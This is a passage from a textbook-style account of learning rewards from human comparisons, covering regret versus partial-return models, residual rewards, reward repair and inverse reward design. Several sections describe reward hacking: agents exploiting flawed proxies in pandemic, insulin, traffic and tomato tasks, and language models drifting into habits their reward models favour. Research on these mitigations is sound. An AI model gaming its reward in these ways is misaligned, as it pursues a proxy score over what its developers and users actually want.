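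None of these methods makes the score a safe measure of success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, software can check the result without a model of people's preferences. Clavier and colleagues give the example of writing code, where the reward can depend on whether the code passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what it does. Developers use such checks in a training stage separate from RLHF. Reward models remain useful for qualities that nobody has written a reliable test for, such as tone or helpfulness.

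A reward learned from comparisons and a test result both enter the Bellman equation as a score for the last token. A test result does not depend on labellers or on the Bradley-Terry model, but it can still be a proxy, since a program may pass every test and fail on other inputs. ShiQ can use test results directly because it learns from single responses with a score, but DPO cannot because its loss requires pairs of responses.

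Developers who add a learned reward to a reward for passing tests have to choose their relative scale. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and failing earns 0. One program passes, but 90% of people prefer the style of another program that fails. The reward model scores the failing program 2.20 points higher, so its total reward is 1.20 points higher. With β = 0.1, and if both programs were equally likely at first, the best policy would favour the failing program by about 160,000 to 1.

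## Whether comparisons reveal a reward or an advantage

The usual method assumes that people compare two clips by the reward the agent collects in each. They may instead judge how good the agent's choices were, given where those choices lead. If so, the method learns an advantage and then uses it as a reward. This often does little harm, but it can make an agent end a task too early or avoid ending it.

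### Two accounts of a comparison

The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards of its steps. For two segments X and Y of the same length, the partial return model, which Christiano and colleagues used, puts these sums into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(X over Y) = σ( partial return of X − partial return of Y )

The regret model replaces the reward with the distance from the best possible play. If V\* and Q\* are the values under the best policy, the regret of a single step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), which is the advantage A\*(s,a) with its sign reversed. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps:

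regret(X) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)] = −Σ A\*(s,a)

P(X over Y) = σ( regret(Y) − regret(X) )

A segment has a regret of zero if every action in it is a best action, and a positive regret otherwise. If every action has only one possible outcome and γ is 1, the values of the states in between cancel:

regret(X) = V\*(start) − [partial return of X + V\*(end)]

Regret therefore takes account of where a segment starts and ends, which partial return ignores.

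*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two segments start in the same place and last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2. In one the agent walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away. Suppose the goal is five steps from the start, so V\*(start) is −5.

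| | Partial return | Value at the end | Sum | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −9 | 4 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the walk towards the goal with probability 1/(1 + e^−4), or about 98%.

The two accounts can favour opposite segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash has not happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

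The reward and advantage accounts predict the same preferences between whole episodes that start in the same state, if chance plays no part. Both episodes then have the same starting value and an end value of zero, so only the rewards differ. The predictions can differ for short clips, which are what people usually judge in robotics and games.

### What people chose in a delivery game

In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 of the 143 participants, excluding people who did badly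 on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one.

The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every path. They used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well each predicted people's choices. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret fits better but leaves a lot unexplained, since the regret model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

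A second test grouped pairs by their difference in partial return. If people cared only about the reward in each path, the start and end states should have made no difference within a group. In the two groups with enough data, people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence that people consider more than the reward within a path.

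The researchers also inferred rewards from the comparisons under each model and computed the best policy for each inferred reward. With little data, the regret model more often produced a policy close to the best one. With more data, both models produced policies close to the best one, although the regret model's policies usually still earned more reward.

Some features of the study favoured regret. The researchers chose many pairs because the two accounts disagree on them, and the participants knew the exact rewards, which real labellers do not. Other features favoured partial return. The best move in the game was often hard to see, and the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the model had done worse than moving at random.

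### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which account people's comparisons should follow if the aim is to learn good behaviour from those comparisons. They call an account identifiable if unlimited comparisons that follow it always lead to a reward and discount factor with the same best policies as the true ones.

The regret model passes this test with or without noise in people's choices. Segments containing only best actions have zero regret, so they rank above all others. Any reward that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same segments highest, and these segments show which actions are best in each state.

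The partial return model can fail in three situations, one of which is when people make no mistakes but outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is 11 and the worse one if it is 9, but under partial return people's comparisons are the same in both cases. Under regret, they prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if they see it lose, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if they see the gamble win. These judgements are more informative, but they require people to ignore luck completely. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and what they are asked.

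Comparisons can also fail when tasks can end after different numbers of steps. Comparing equally long segments cannot show whether an ordinary step is worth −1 or +1. In the walk to the goal, however, the best policy is to reach the goal if a step is worth −1 and to avoid it if a step is worth +1. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for noisy comparisons of segments therefore depends on people also comparing segments of different lengths.

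The third failure affects segments of one step. Their partial return contains no later rewards, so comparisons say nothing about γ.

However, preferences based on regret do not reveal the reward itself. Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so under the regret model about 67% of people would prefer the last step of the three-state chain to the first, whether the rewards are original or shaped. Comparisons of short segments can reveal shaping only if people judge the segments by their rewards.

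### Using an advantage as a reward

The training procedure is the same under either account. It assigns each step a number, g(s,a), and adjusts these numbers until their sums fit people's choices. The learned g approximates the reward if people choose by partial return, and the advantage if they choose by regret. Knox and colleagues examined in 2024 what happens when a program then uses this advantage as a reward.

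With exact advantages, the best policies stay the same. This follows from a more general theorem. If the highest reward available in every state is 0, the best policies are those that always choose an action with a reward of 0. No reward is positive, so no state can have a value above 0. The agent can always choose an action that gives 0, so no state has a value below 0 either. All values are therefore 0, and the Bellman equation becomes

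Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × 0 = r(s,a)

Advantages meet the condition because the best action in a state always has an advantage of 0. In the original chain, they equal the rewards that shaping produces with the ideal potential, V\*, which are −0.69 for going on from s1 and 0 for every other step. They also give the same behaviour for any γ, because there is no future value left to discount.

The agent could take the action with the highest advantage, so reinforcement learning adds computation without any benefit. The longer preprint, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), reports the same ordering in 100 small gridworlds, where a program used the regret model to generate 100,000 comparisons without noise. Q-learning learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage, with no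 further learning, did better still.

Some newer methods skip the reward. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret model, trains a policy directly on comparisons, much as DPO does for language models. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream models of preferences, and uses contrastive preference learning because it avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

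An advantage is less useful than a reward when the environment changes, because it reflects the consequences of actions in the environment where people judged them.

### The undetermined constant

Learned advantages can all be off by the same constant, which is a particularly harmful kind of error. Adding a constant c to every step doesn't change how segments of equal length compare, so training can settle on any c, and the highest learned advantage in a state need not be 0.

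Suppose c is 0.5 in the original chain. The exit at s1 then has a reward of 0.5. Going on has a reward of −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19, followed by two steps worth 0.5 each. With γ = 0.9, its total is

−0.19 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67

The agent now goes on, although exiting is better. Any c above about 0.40 has this effect.

A negative constant makes the agent stop too early. In the version of the chain where the last step has a reward of 2, going on is better than exiting by 0.12. With c = −0.1, the exit is worth −0.22 and the three steps to the goal are worth −0.27 in total, so the agent exits. An agent that just picks the highest number in each state makes neither mistake, because c changes every option's number by the same amount.

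If the agent can return to an earlier state, the effect may be much larger. Without discounting, a loop with a positive total becomes a positive cycle like those praise can create, and the agent never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the task, even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues predicted that the total of the best loop would determine whether reinforcement learning on the estimates did better or worse than choosing the highest estimate. They compared the two in 1,080 training runs on 90 small gridworlds. The preprint reports that performance differed in 75 runs and that 73 of these fitted the prediction. In the other two, both methods did nearly as well as possible.

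Comparisons can reveal the constant if they include steps after the task has ended. The program treats the final state as one where the agent stays forever with a reward of 0, and it adds these idle steps to segments that finish early. In the original chain, one segment might consist of the exit and an idle step, and another of the two steps from s2 to the goal. Neither contains a mistake, so under the regret model people choose each half the time. With c = 0.5, the learned numbers add up to 0.5 for the first segment and 1 for the second, so the predicted share of people who prefer the second is 62%. This mismatch raises the loss, so training moves c towards 0.

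Knox and colleagues tested this in 30 random gridworlds with segments of three steps. The learned advantage worked poorly as a reward without the idle steps and much better with them. An agent that chose the action with the highest estimated advantage did about equally well either way. The idle steps brought the highest estimate in each state closer to 0 but not to 0, so some arbitrary bias for or against ending the task remained. This bias may partly explain why researchers often give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

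### Discounting between turns of a conversation

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. They say that the developers of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar systems in effect set γ to 0 between one response and the next turn of the conversation, because training counts no value from later turns. The usual γ of 1 applies between the tokens of a single response.

If people's comparisons reveal a reward, this choice is hard to justify for a conversation with several turns, because a response can affect everything that follows. If the comparisons reveal an advantage, the choice is harmless, because the response with the highest advantage is the best one whatever γ is.

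Suppose a user says that a program crashes but does not show the code. The model can guess at a fix or ask to see the code. The guess earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later. The question earns 0 now but leads to an answer that earns 2 in the next turn. The true discount factor γ between turns is 0.9.

| | Reward now | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fix | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Ask for the code | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

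If labellers judge only the immediate reward, 73% prefer the guess, so training with γ = 0 teaches the model to guess. But if they judge the advantage, 69% prefer the question, and the same training teaches the model to ask. Setting γ to 0 is therefore right only if labellers take the rest of the conversation into account.

It is not clear that comparisons of chatbot responses reveal an advantage. The participants in the delivery game knew the rules and could see the destination, whereas a labeller has to imagine how a user will reply. The success of chatbots doesn't show which account is right either. If the conversation ends after one response, the advantage is that response's reward minus the reward of the best possible response. The best possible reward is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared, and the two accounts make identical predictions. Hatgis-Kessell,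 Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most RLHF for language models involves single decisions of this kind and that, to their knowledge, comparisons of longer conversations are not yet widely used in training.

The difference would matter more if developers started adding up learned scores over several turns. If the scores were advantages plus a positive constant, the model could raise its total by prolonging the conversation, because each extra turn would add the constant again.

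*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret account to language models, using negative regret as the score in a method similar to DPO. It argues that people look ahead and compare a response with what the model could have said instead. This is a plausible description of careful labelling, but it is an argument rather than a measurement of how people judge.

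### Changing how people compare

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people choose between paths in whichever way the program assumes. They reused the delivery game and taught all participants its rewards. Showing people the partial return or the regret of each path made their choices follow that quantity significantly more closely, though nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the two also worked, with ten participants in each group.

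The training did not always carry over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. People trained on partial return still followed it more closely than an untrained group did, but training on regret made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Training on regret also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained participants' choices already fitted regret better than the choices of people trained on partial return fitted partial return. That close fit to regret without training supports the 2022 finding about what people do by default, though again in a grid game with known rewards.

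Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people.

The researchers also added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, to separate good decisions from good luck. If two vans enter the same tunnel and one comes out next to the destination, both have the same regret. A third measure, change in expected return, is higher for the lucky van because it adds the reward collected to the value of the final state and subtracts the value of the starting state. When outcomes don't depend on chance, this measure equals negative regret. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to judge by change in expected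 return. Their choices moved significantly towards regret instead, so the effect of a question is hard to predict.

People may also care about things that neither account includes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared clips of robot movements, each labeled with its total reward. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. This counts against partial return, but it is weak evidence for regret, because the volunteers may have disliked the style of the movement, which the reward did not measure.

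### Whose future behaviour people imagine

The regret model assumes that people know the best possible play and judge each action as if the agent will play perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge by what they believe the agent can do. Its formula replaces the regret model's A\* with the advantage under the policy the person imagines, and is otherwise the same.

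One example compares a short road along a cliff with a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a driver who makes mistakes may go over the edge. If labellers assume perfect driving and prefer the short road, training can produce a car that takes the cliff road and falls.

The researchers tested this in a gridworld with cliffs. A program generated the comparisons, and the agent made random moves at a fixed rate. The table gives the average return after training.

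| Rate of random moves | Labels assume no random moves | Labels assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Assuming perfect play worked better for an agent that made few mistakes and worse for one that made many. The difference at 0.3 is small, so the clearest evidence for matching the labels to the agent's ability comes from the least reliable agent.

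Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the rules, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Those who saw the crash also described the car's abilities less favourably, which suggests that it changed their beliefs about the car rather than just reminding them of accidents.

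The result fits the earlier finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people judged the same step differently depending on what a dog had done before. COACH similarly measures an action against the agent's current policy rather than the best policy.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also objects that labellers may not know the best policy. In its model, people score a segment by adding up its rewards, plus an estimate of how well the policy they are watching will do from the last step onwards. This still explains why people prefer a walk towards the goal, without requiring them to work out the best policy. Unlike regret, this score does not subtract the value of the starting state, so an agent that starts close to the goal gets credit for its position. Knox and colleagues (2022) tested a similar score that assumed the best policy after the segment, and rewards learned with the regret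 model did as well as or better than rewards learned with that score.

If beliefs about the agent affect comparisons, developers can show labellers how the agent currently behaves before asking them to choose. Dandekar and colleagues recommend using a representative sample of its behaviour and repeating this as training continues. A sample that hid the agent's failures would also change people's choices, but would make their feedback less reliable.

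## Correcting a hand-written reward with comparisons

Designers can often write a reward that is partly right. Learning a whole new reward from comparisons wastes that knowledge, and potential-based shaping cannot repair the mistakes, because it leaves the best policies unchanged. Instead, a program can keep the written reward and learn a correction from comparisons, which it adds at every step:

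corrected reward = r_proxy(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')

Here r_proxy is the written reward and g is the correction. This form can represent any true reward, because g can be the difference between the true reward and the proxy. Learning g takes fewer comparisons than learning the whole reward when g is simpler. For example, if a proxy wrongly rewards one square of a grid, g can be negative for steps into that square and zero for all other steps.

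### Residual reward models

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), by Cao and colleagues, applies this idea to robots. It calls the correction the residual and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of the proxy and the residual. Training changes only the residual. The residual model takes the state, the action and the proxy's score for the step as input.

The residual always lies between −1 and 1, so how much it can correct the proxy depends on the proxy's scale. If the proxy gives one step 3 and another 0, the residual can reduce the gap to 1 but cannot reverse the order. If the proxy's scores differ by only a hundredth, the residual can easily outweigh the difference. The program therefore scales the proxy down when its scores vary too widely.

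The researchers tried three kinds of proxy: simple formulas such as the negative distance between the robot's hand and an object, reward code written by GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. In simulated tasks such as opening a door, agents learned faster with all three than with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In two of these tasks, agents trained on a proxy alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained with the residual as well succeeded 100% of the time.

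The proxy also made learning less sensitive to wrong labels. When a program flipped 10% of the labels in a button-pressing task, learning the whole reward succeeded 16% of the time, while starting from a hand-written proxy succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% flipped, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%. Most experiments used labels from a program, but the proxy-based method also learned faster than PEBBLE from 400 comparisons by five volunteers.

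A plausible proxy can still be a poor starting point. For a walking robot, GPT-5 chose the right quantities (speed, posture and height) but added them together, so a robot that stood still at the right height could collect half the maximum reward. The task's true reward multiplies posture by speed, so standing still earns little. The residual first had to cancel the reward for standing, and learning was slower than with a simple penalty for leaning over.

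The method worked even when the researchers reversed the sign of a good proxy. The residual's model takes the proxy's score as an input, so it can learn that lower scores are better. In a door-unlocking task, however, learning was slower with the reversed proxy than with no proxy.

### Repairing a reward in rounds

The proxies in these robot tasks mostly led the agent in a useful direction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) considers proxies that lead to bad behaviour when an agent optimises them. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy to provide other behaviour for comparison. This policy does not have to be good, and might come from simple rules or a few demonstrations.

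Each round has four steps:

1. The program trains an agent on the current reward, which in the first round is the proxy alone.
2. It records episodes from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. A person compares each of the agent's episodes with each of the reference policy's episodes.
4. The program fits a new g to all comparisons so far and adds it to the original proxy.

The next round starts with an agent trained on the corrected reward. If this agent finds another loophole, people can see the new behaviour in its episodes and reject it. Comparing two episodes of the same agent would often be less informative, because both may exploit the same mistake in the reward.

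### Which of two scores to change

Suppose the proxy scores episode A at 10 and episode B at 6, but people prefer B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score minus B's should be −2.2 instead of 4, so the gap has to change by 6.2. The program can lower A to 3.8 or raise B to 12.2, and both changes fit the comparisons equally well. PBRR chooses between them with a loss that has three terms:

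loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over labels that agree with the proxy + λ₂ × average of g(preferred episode)² over labels that disagree with it

Here g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections along episode A, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The preference loss is the usual one, applied to the corrected reward. The next term penalises corrections to either episode's reward when the proxy already ranks the two episodes as the person does. When the proxy ranks them wrongly, the last term penalises only corrections to the preferred episode's reward.

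In the example, 90% of the labels favour B and disagree with the proxy. For these, lowering A has no penalty, while raising B has a penalty of 6.2² × λ₂ ≈ 38λ₂. The other 10% favour A and agree with the proxy, so they add a penalty of about 38λ₁ to either change. Lowering A therefore has the smaller total penalty.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer this direction because most known cases of reward hacking (getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want) come from proxies that score something too highly. Lowering a score also helps the agent explore. Suppose the proxy scores a third option, C, at 8, and people would like C best. If the program lowers A to 3.8, the next agent tries C. If it raises B to 12.2, the next agent copies the reference policy and may never try C.

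The same preference can leave the agent stuck. Suppose D is the best option, but the proxy scores it at only 5. After the program lowers A's score, the agent chooses C. People prefer C to B, as the proxy predicts, so nothing prompts a further correction and nobody sees D. The final agent is better than the reference policy but not the best possible.

The penalties weaken as the number of labels that agree with the proxy grows. With enough data, the preference loss dominates, and the program can raise scores as well as lower them.

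### Four flawed rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks that other researchers had used to study reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What an agent does with it | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | Imitates real governments |
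| Give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Control some of the cars joining a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars cannot join | Imitates a few examples of simulated human driving |
| Water all the tomatoes on a grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

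*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) divides existing remedies for reward hacking into correcting the reward, restricting how the agent optimises a fixed proxy, and involving people directly. The five methods compared with PBRR covered all three. One kept the proxy and penalised the agent for departing from the reference policy, much as the KL penalty does for language models. Two learned the whole reward from comparisons, one with such a penalty and one without. The other two learned a residual, again one with the penalty and one without. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best form of penalty for these methods, an advantage PBRR did not have.

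By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat all five competitors in every task, and its agents did better than the reference policy. After two corrections, it was well ahead in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic control, learning the whole reward from comparisons did equally well. Later tests with nine runs per method gave similar results. PBRR was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round in every task except traffic control, and no competitor was significantly better than PBRR in any task once the comparisons had begun.

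The tomato task shows how the other methods can fail. People preferred episodes with more visits to tomatoes, so after 1,800 comparisons the method that learned the whole reward was rewarding every visit. The agent stayed at one tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The residual method compared only episodes from agents trained on the proxy, and those agents were heading for the sprinkler. People preferred the episodes that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the method raised the reward for those squares, and the agent never explored the upper half of the grid.

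### Which parts of the method matter

When the researchers replaced the three-term loss with the ordinary preference loss, PBRR became less stable and earned less in all four tasks. In the tomato task, the program gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied it. Adding the three-term loss to the residual methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in traffic control. Both the loss and the comparisons with a reference policy seem to matter in most of these tasks.

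Removing just one of the two penalties made a difference only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The penalty that protects scores the proxy already ranks correctly mattered more in the pandemic task, while the one that protects the preferred episode mattered more in the insulin task.

The reference policy could be very poor. Replacing it with a randomly initialised one barely changed the results, probably because the random policy still visited states that the agent avoided. The proxy, however, had to contain some information about the task. PBRR did not come close to the best performance in the tomato task when the proxy was a random neural network.

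PBRR can also work when the proxy undervalues good behavior. In the insulin task, the proxy scored good treatment too low because good treatment costs money, yet PBRR still did best. Lowering the score of cheap, harmful treatment can have the same effect as raising the score of good treatment, because the agent's choice depends on the difference between the two scores. In another test, the researchers penalized the tomato agent for visiting a third of the tomatoes. With PBRR, the agent eventually learned to water nearly all the tomatoes, but this took more comparisons.

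### Longer training and simulated judges

A corrected reward is still a proxy, so over-optimisation remains possible. The researchers tested for it by training new agents on the corrected rewards for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. In the pandemic and traffic tasks, performance stayed the same or improved. In the insulin task, the new agents did well at first but got worse after much more training. The researchers recommend training a new agent for as long as the agents in the repair rounds.

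In the experiments, a program, not people, produced the labels from the true reward, using the same Bradley-Terry model that PBRR assumes. Real judgements could depart from this model. Doubling the noise in the tomato task lowered performance; a choice that had been right 90% of the time was then right only 75% of the time.

The amount of feedback would also be a problem. One round took 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. If each comparison took five seconds, as with the short clips used by Christiano and colleagues, a pandemic round would take nearly nine hours. It would actually take much longer, because each comparison covers two complete courses of a pandemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole episodes because people's judgements of short segments seem to follow regret, which is too hard to compute in these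 tasks. Whole episodes make the simulated labels more realistic but make it harder to work out which steps were wrong.

The theory does not fully cover the experiments either. One theorem shows that the method's cumulative regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best policy, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. But the theorem assumes that an episode's return is a weighted sum of known features. It is also about a version of PBRR that sometimes replaces the agent and the reference policy with the two policies whose difference is most uncertain given the data. Finding such policies is impractical in large tasks, so the main experiments always compared the agent with the reference policy.

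Another theorem shows that, in this simpler version, if the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people judge by regret without mistakes and compare every possible pair of episodes from the two policies. The simulated judges made noisy choices based on rewards and saw only a sample of episodes. The theorem also does not guarantee that the policy will stop changing, or that it will be the best one.

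### Subtracting penalties from a learned reward

Language-model training can reverse this arrangement by adding written corrections to a learned reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 responses and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It describes any new habit in words, and another model checks every response for it. Each habit found in a response lowers that response's reward by 0.5. The program drops a penalty once the habit no longer appears in the responses it checks.

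The researchers trained one model to write clinical counselling replies and another to write stories. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The reward models' scores kept rising while results on separate benchmarks fell. With penalties, the benchmark result near the end of training was 3.84 instead of 3.39 for counselling and 60.8 instead of 56.0 for stories, although the reward models scored these responses lower. Retraining the reward model on the habits the program had found did not prevent reward hacking.

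Like PBRR, this method mainly lowers the score of behaviour that the current reward encourages. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule for image generation. If a check finds a known trick, the program sets any positive preference reward to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. Images without the trick earn no bonus, because a bonus would give the image model something new to exploit.

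These corrections depend on a person or a model detecting the bad behaviour. PBRR gets that judgement from comparisons, while the penalties for language models come from another language model, which may miss problems that people would notice.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer's reward can also show where it should not be trusted, before anyone has seen the agent misbehave. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that the designer tested the reward, at least mentally, in a particular training environment, and probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour there.

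In one example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. The reward favours dirt paths over grass and leaves out lava, because there is none in the training environment. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it optimises the reward as written.

Inverse reward design uses Bayesian inference to work out which true rewards are plausible. For each candidate, the written reward has a probability

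P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × J)

where J is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Two true rewards that differ only in the value of lava give the same J, because the robot meets no lava in training. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it remains.

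The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a step onto lava might have a reward of −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and a detour has a reward of −2. The expected reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, which is −10 for lava, so it takes the detour.

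In simulated grids, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which attracted robots that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design also became harder, because the program had to infer the plausible rewards from behaviour planned with these labels instead of the original numbers.

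The calculation is difficult because the program has to work out what behaviour would result from each of the other rewards the designer could have written. One approximation is to compute the best behaviour for the written reward in the training environment, treat it as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infer the true reward from these demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards need not come from the same set as the rewards the designer could write. A designer may therefore care about lava even if the available reward has no term for it.

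Inverse reward design needs no comparisons, but it relies on the written reward working well in the training environment. The four proxy rewards in the PBRR experiments don't meet this condition, because they lead to bad behaviour in the same tasks where PBRR has to repair them. Inverse reward design would then treat that bad behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted.

A robot that plans for the worst also cannot tell whether something new is good or bad, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions. It could, for example, ask the designer to compare a route through the unfamiliar area with a route around it, and the answer would provide the evidence that the written reward lacks.

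## Feedback that changes how states are represented

Feedback can correct a reward only if the program's description of a state includes what people are judging. A simple way to compute a reward from such a description is

r(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, such as the height of a robot's hand, and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Feedback can change the weights, which set how much each feature counts, or the features themselves.

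### Two states that look the same

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and the features φ(s) contain only the height of its hand. A person gives +1 when the hand is over the bare desk and −1 when it is at the same height over a laptop. The two positions have the same φ(s), so they get the same reward whatever the weights are. Researchers call this state aliasing. If the person judges both positions equally often, the reward with the smallest squared error is the average, 0. If three quarters of the judgements are of the bare desk, the best-fitting reward is 0.5.

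Comparisons don't help either. The difference between the two scores is w·φ(desk) − w·φ(laptop) = 0, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 50% of people will prefer the bare desk. Even if everyone prefers it, the loss is 0.69 whatever the weights are, so training doesn't change them. A neural network in place of the weights would have the same problem. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a program can learn, however flexible the function that combines those features.

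The result can be worse than an average if the missing feature happens to correlate with a recorded one. If the hand was usually low when it passed over the laptop, the program may learn that people want the coffee carried high. The robot will then carry it high over the laptop.

This mistake affects the robot's choices through the Bellman equation. Suppose the robot can go over the laptop and reach the goal one step later, or go over the bare desk and reach it two steps later. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, and γ is 0.9. If both positions have the same reward r, the laptop route is worth r + 0.9 and the desk route r + 0.81, so the robot chooses the laptop route whatever the value of r.

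We can now add a feature that is 1 over the laptop and 0 elsewhere, and count the hand's usual height as 1. The desk position becomes (1, 0) and the laptop position (1, 1). The weights (1, −2) reproduce the person's judgements exactly. The desk route is worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and the laptop route −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the robot goes round the laptop.

### Reward features, policy features and a larger state

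Adding the laptop feature changed the reward term and therefore the best route. Feedback can also change the features that the policy and the value function use. In the first section's example of the dog in the corridor, the rewards were correct, but the agent always exited if its features left out the dog.

Such an agent also computes values from features, for example as V(s) = v·φ(s). If φ(s) leaves out the dog, the Bellman updates pull the same value estimate towards 2 on some days and towards 0 on others, so it settles in between. Adding the dog to φ(s) lets the agent learn two separate values. Better policy features change whether the agent can find and carry out the behaviour the reward favours, but not which behaviour that is.

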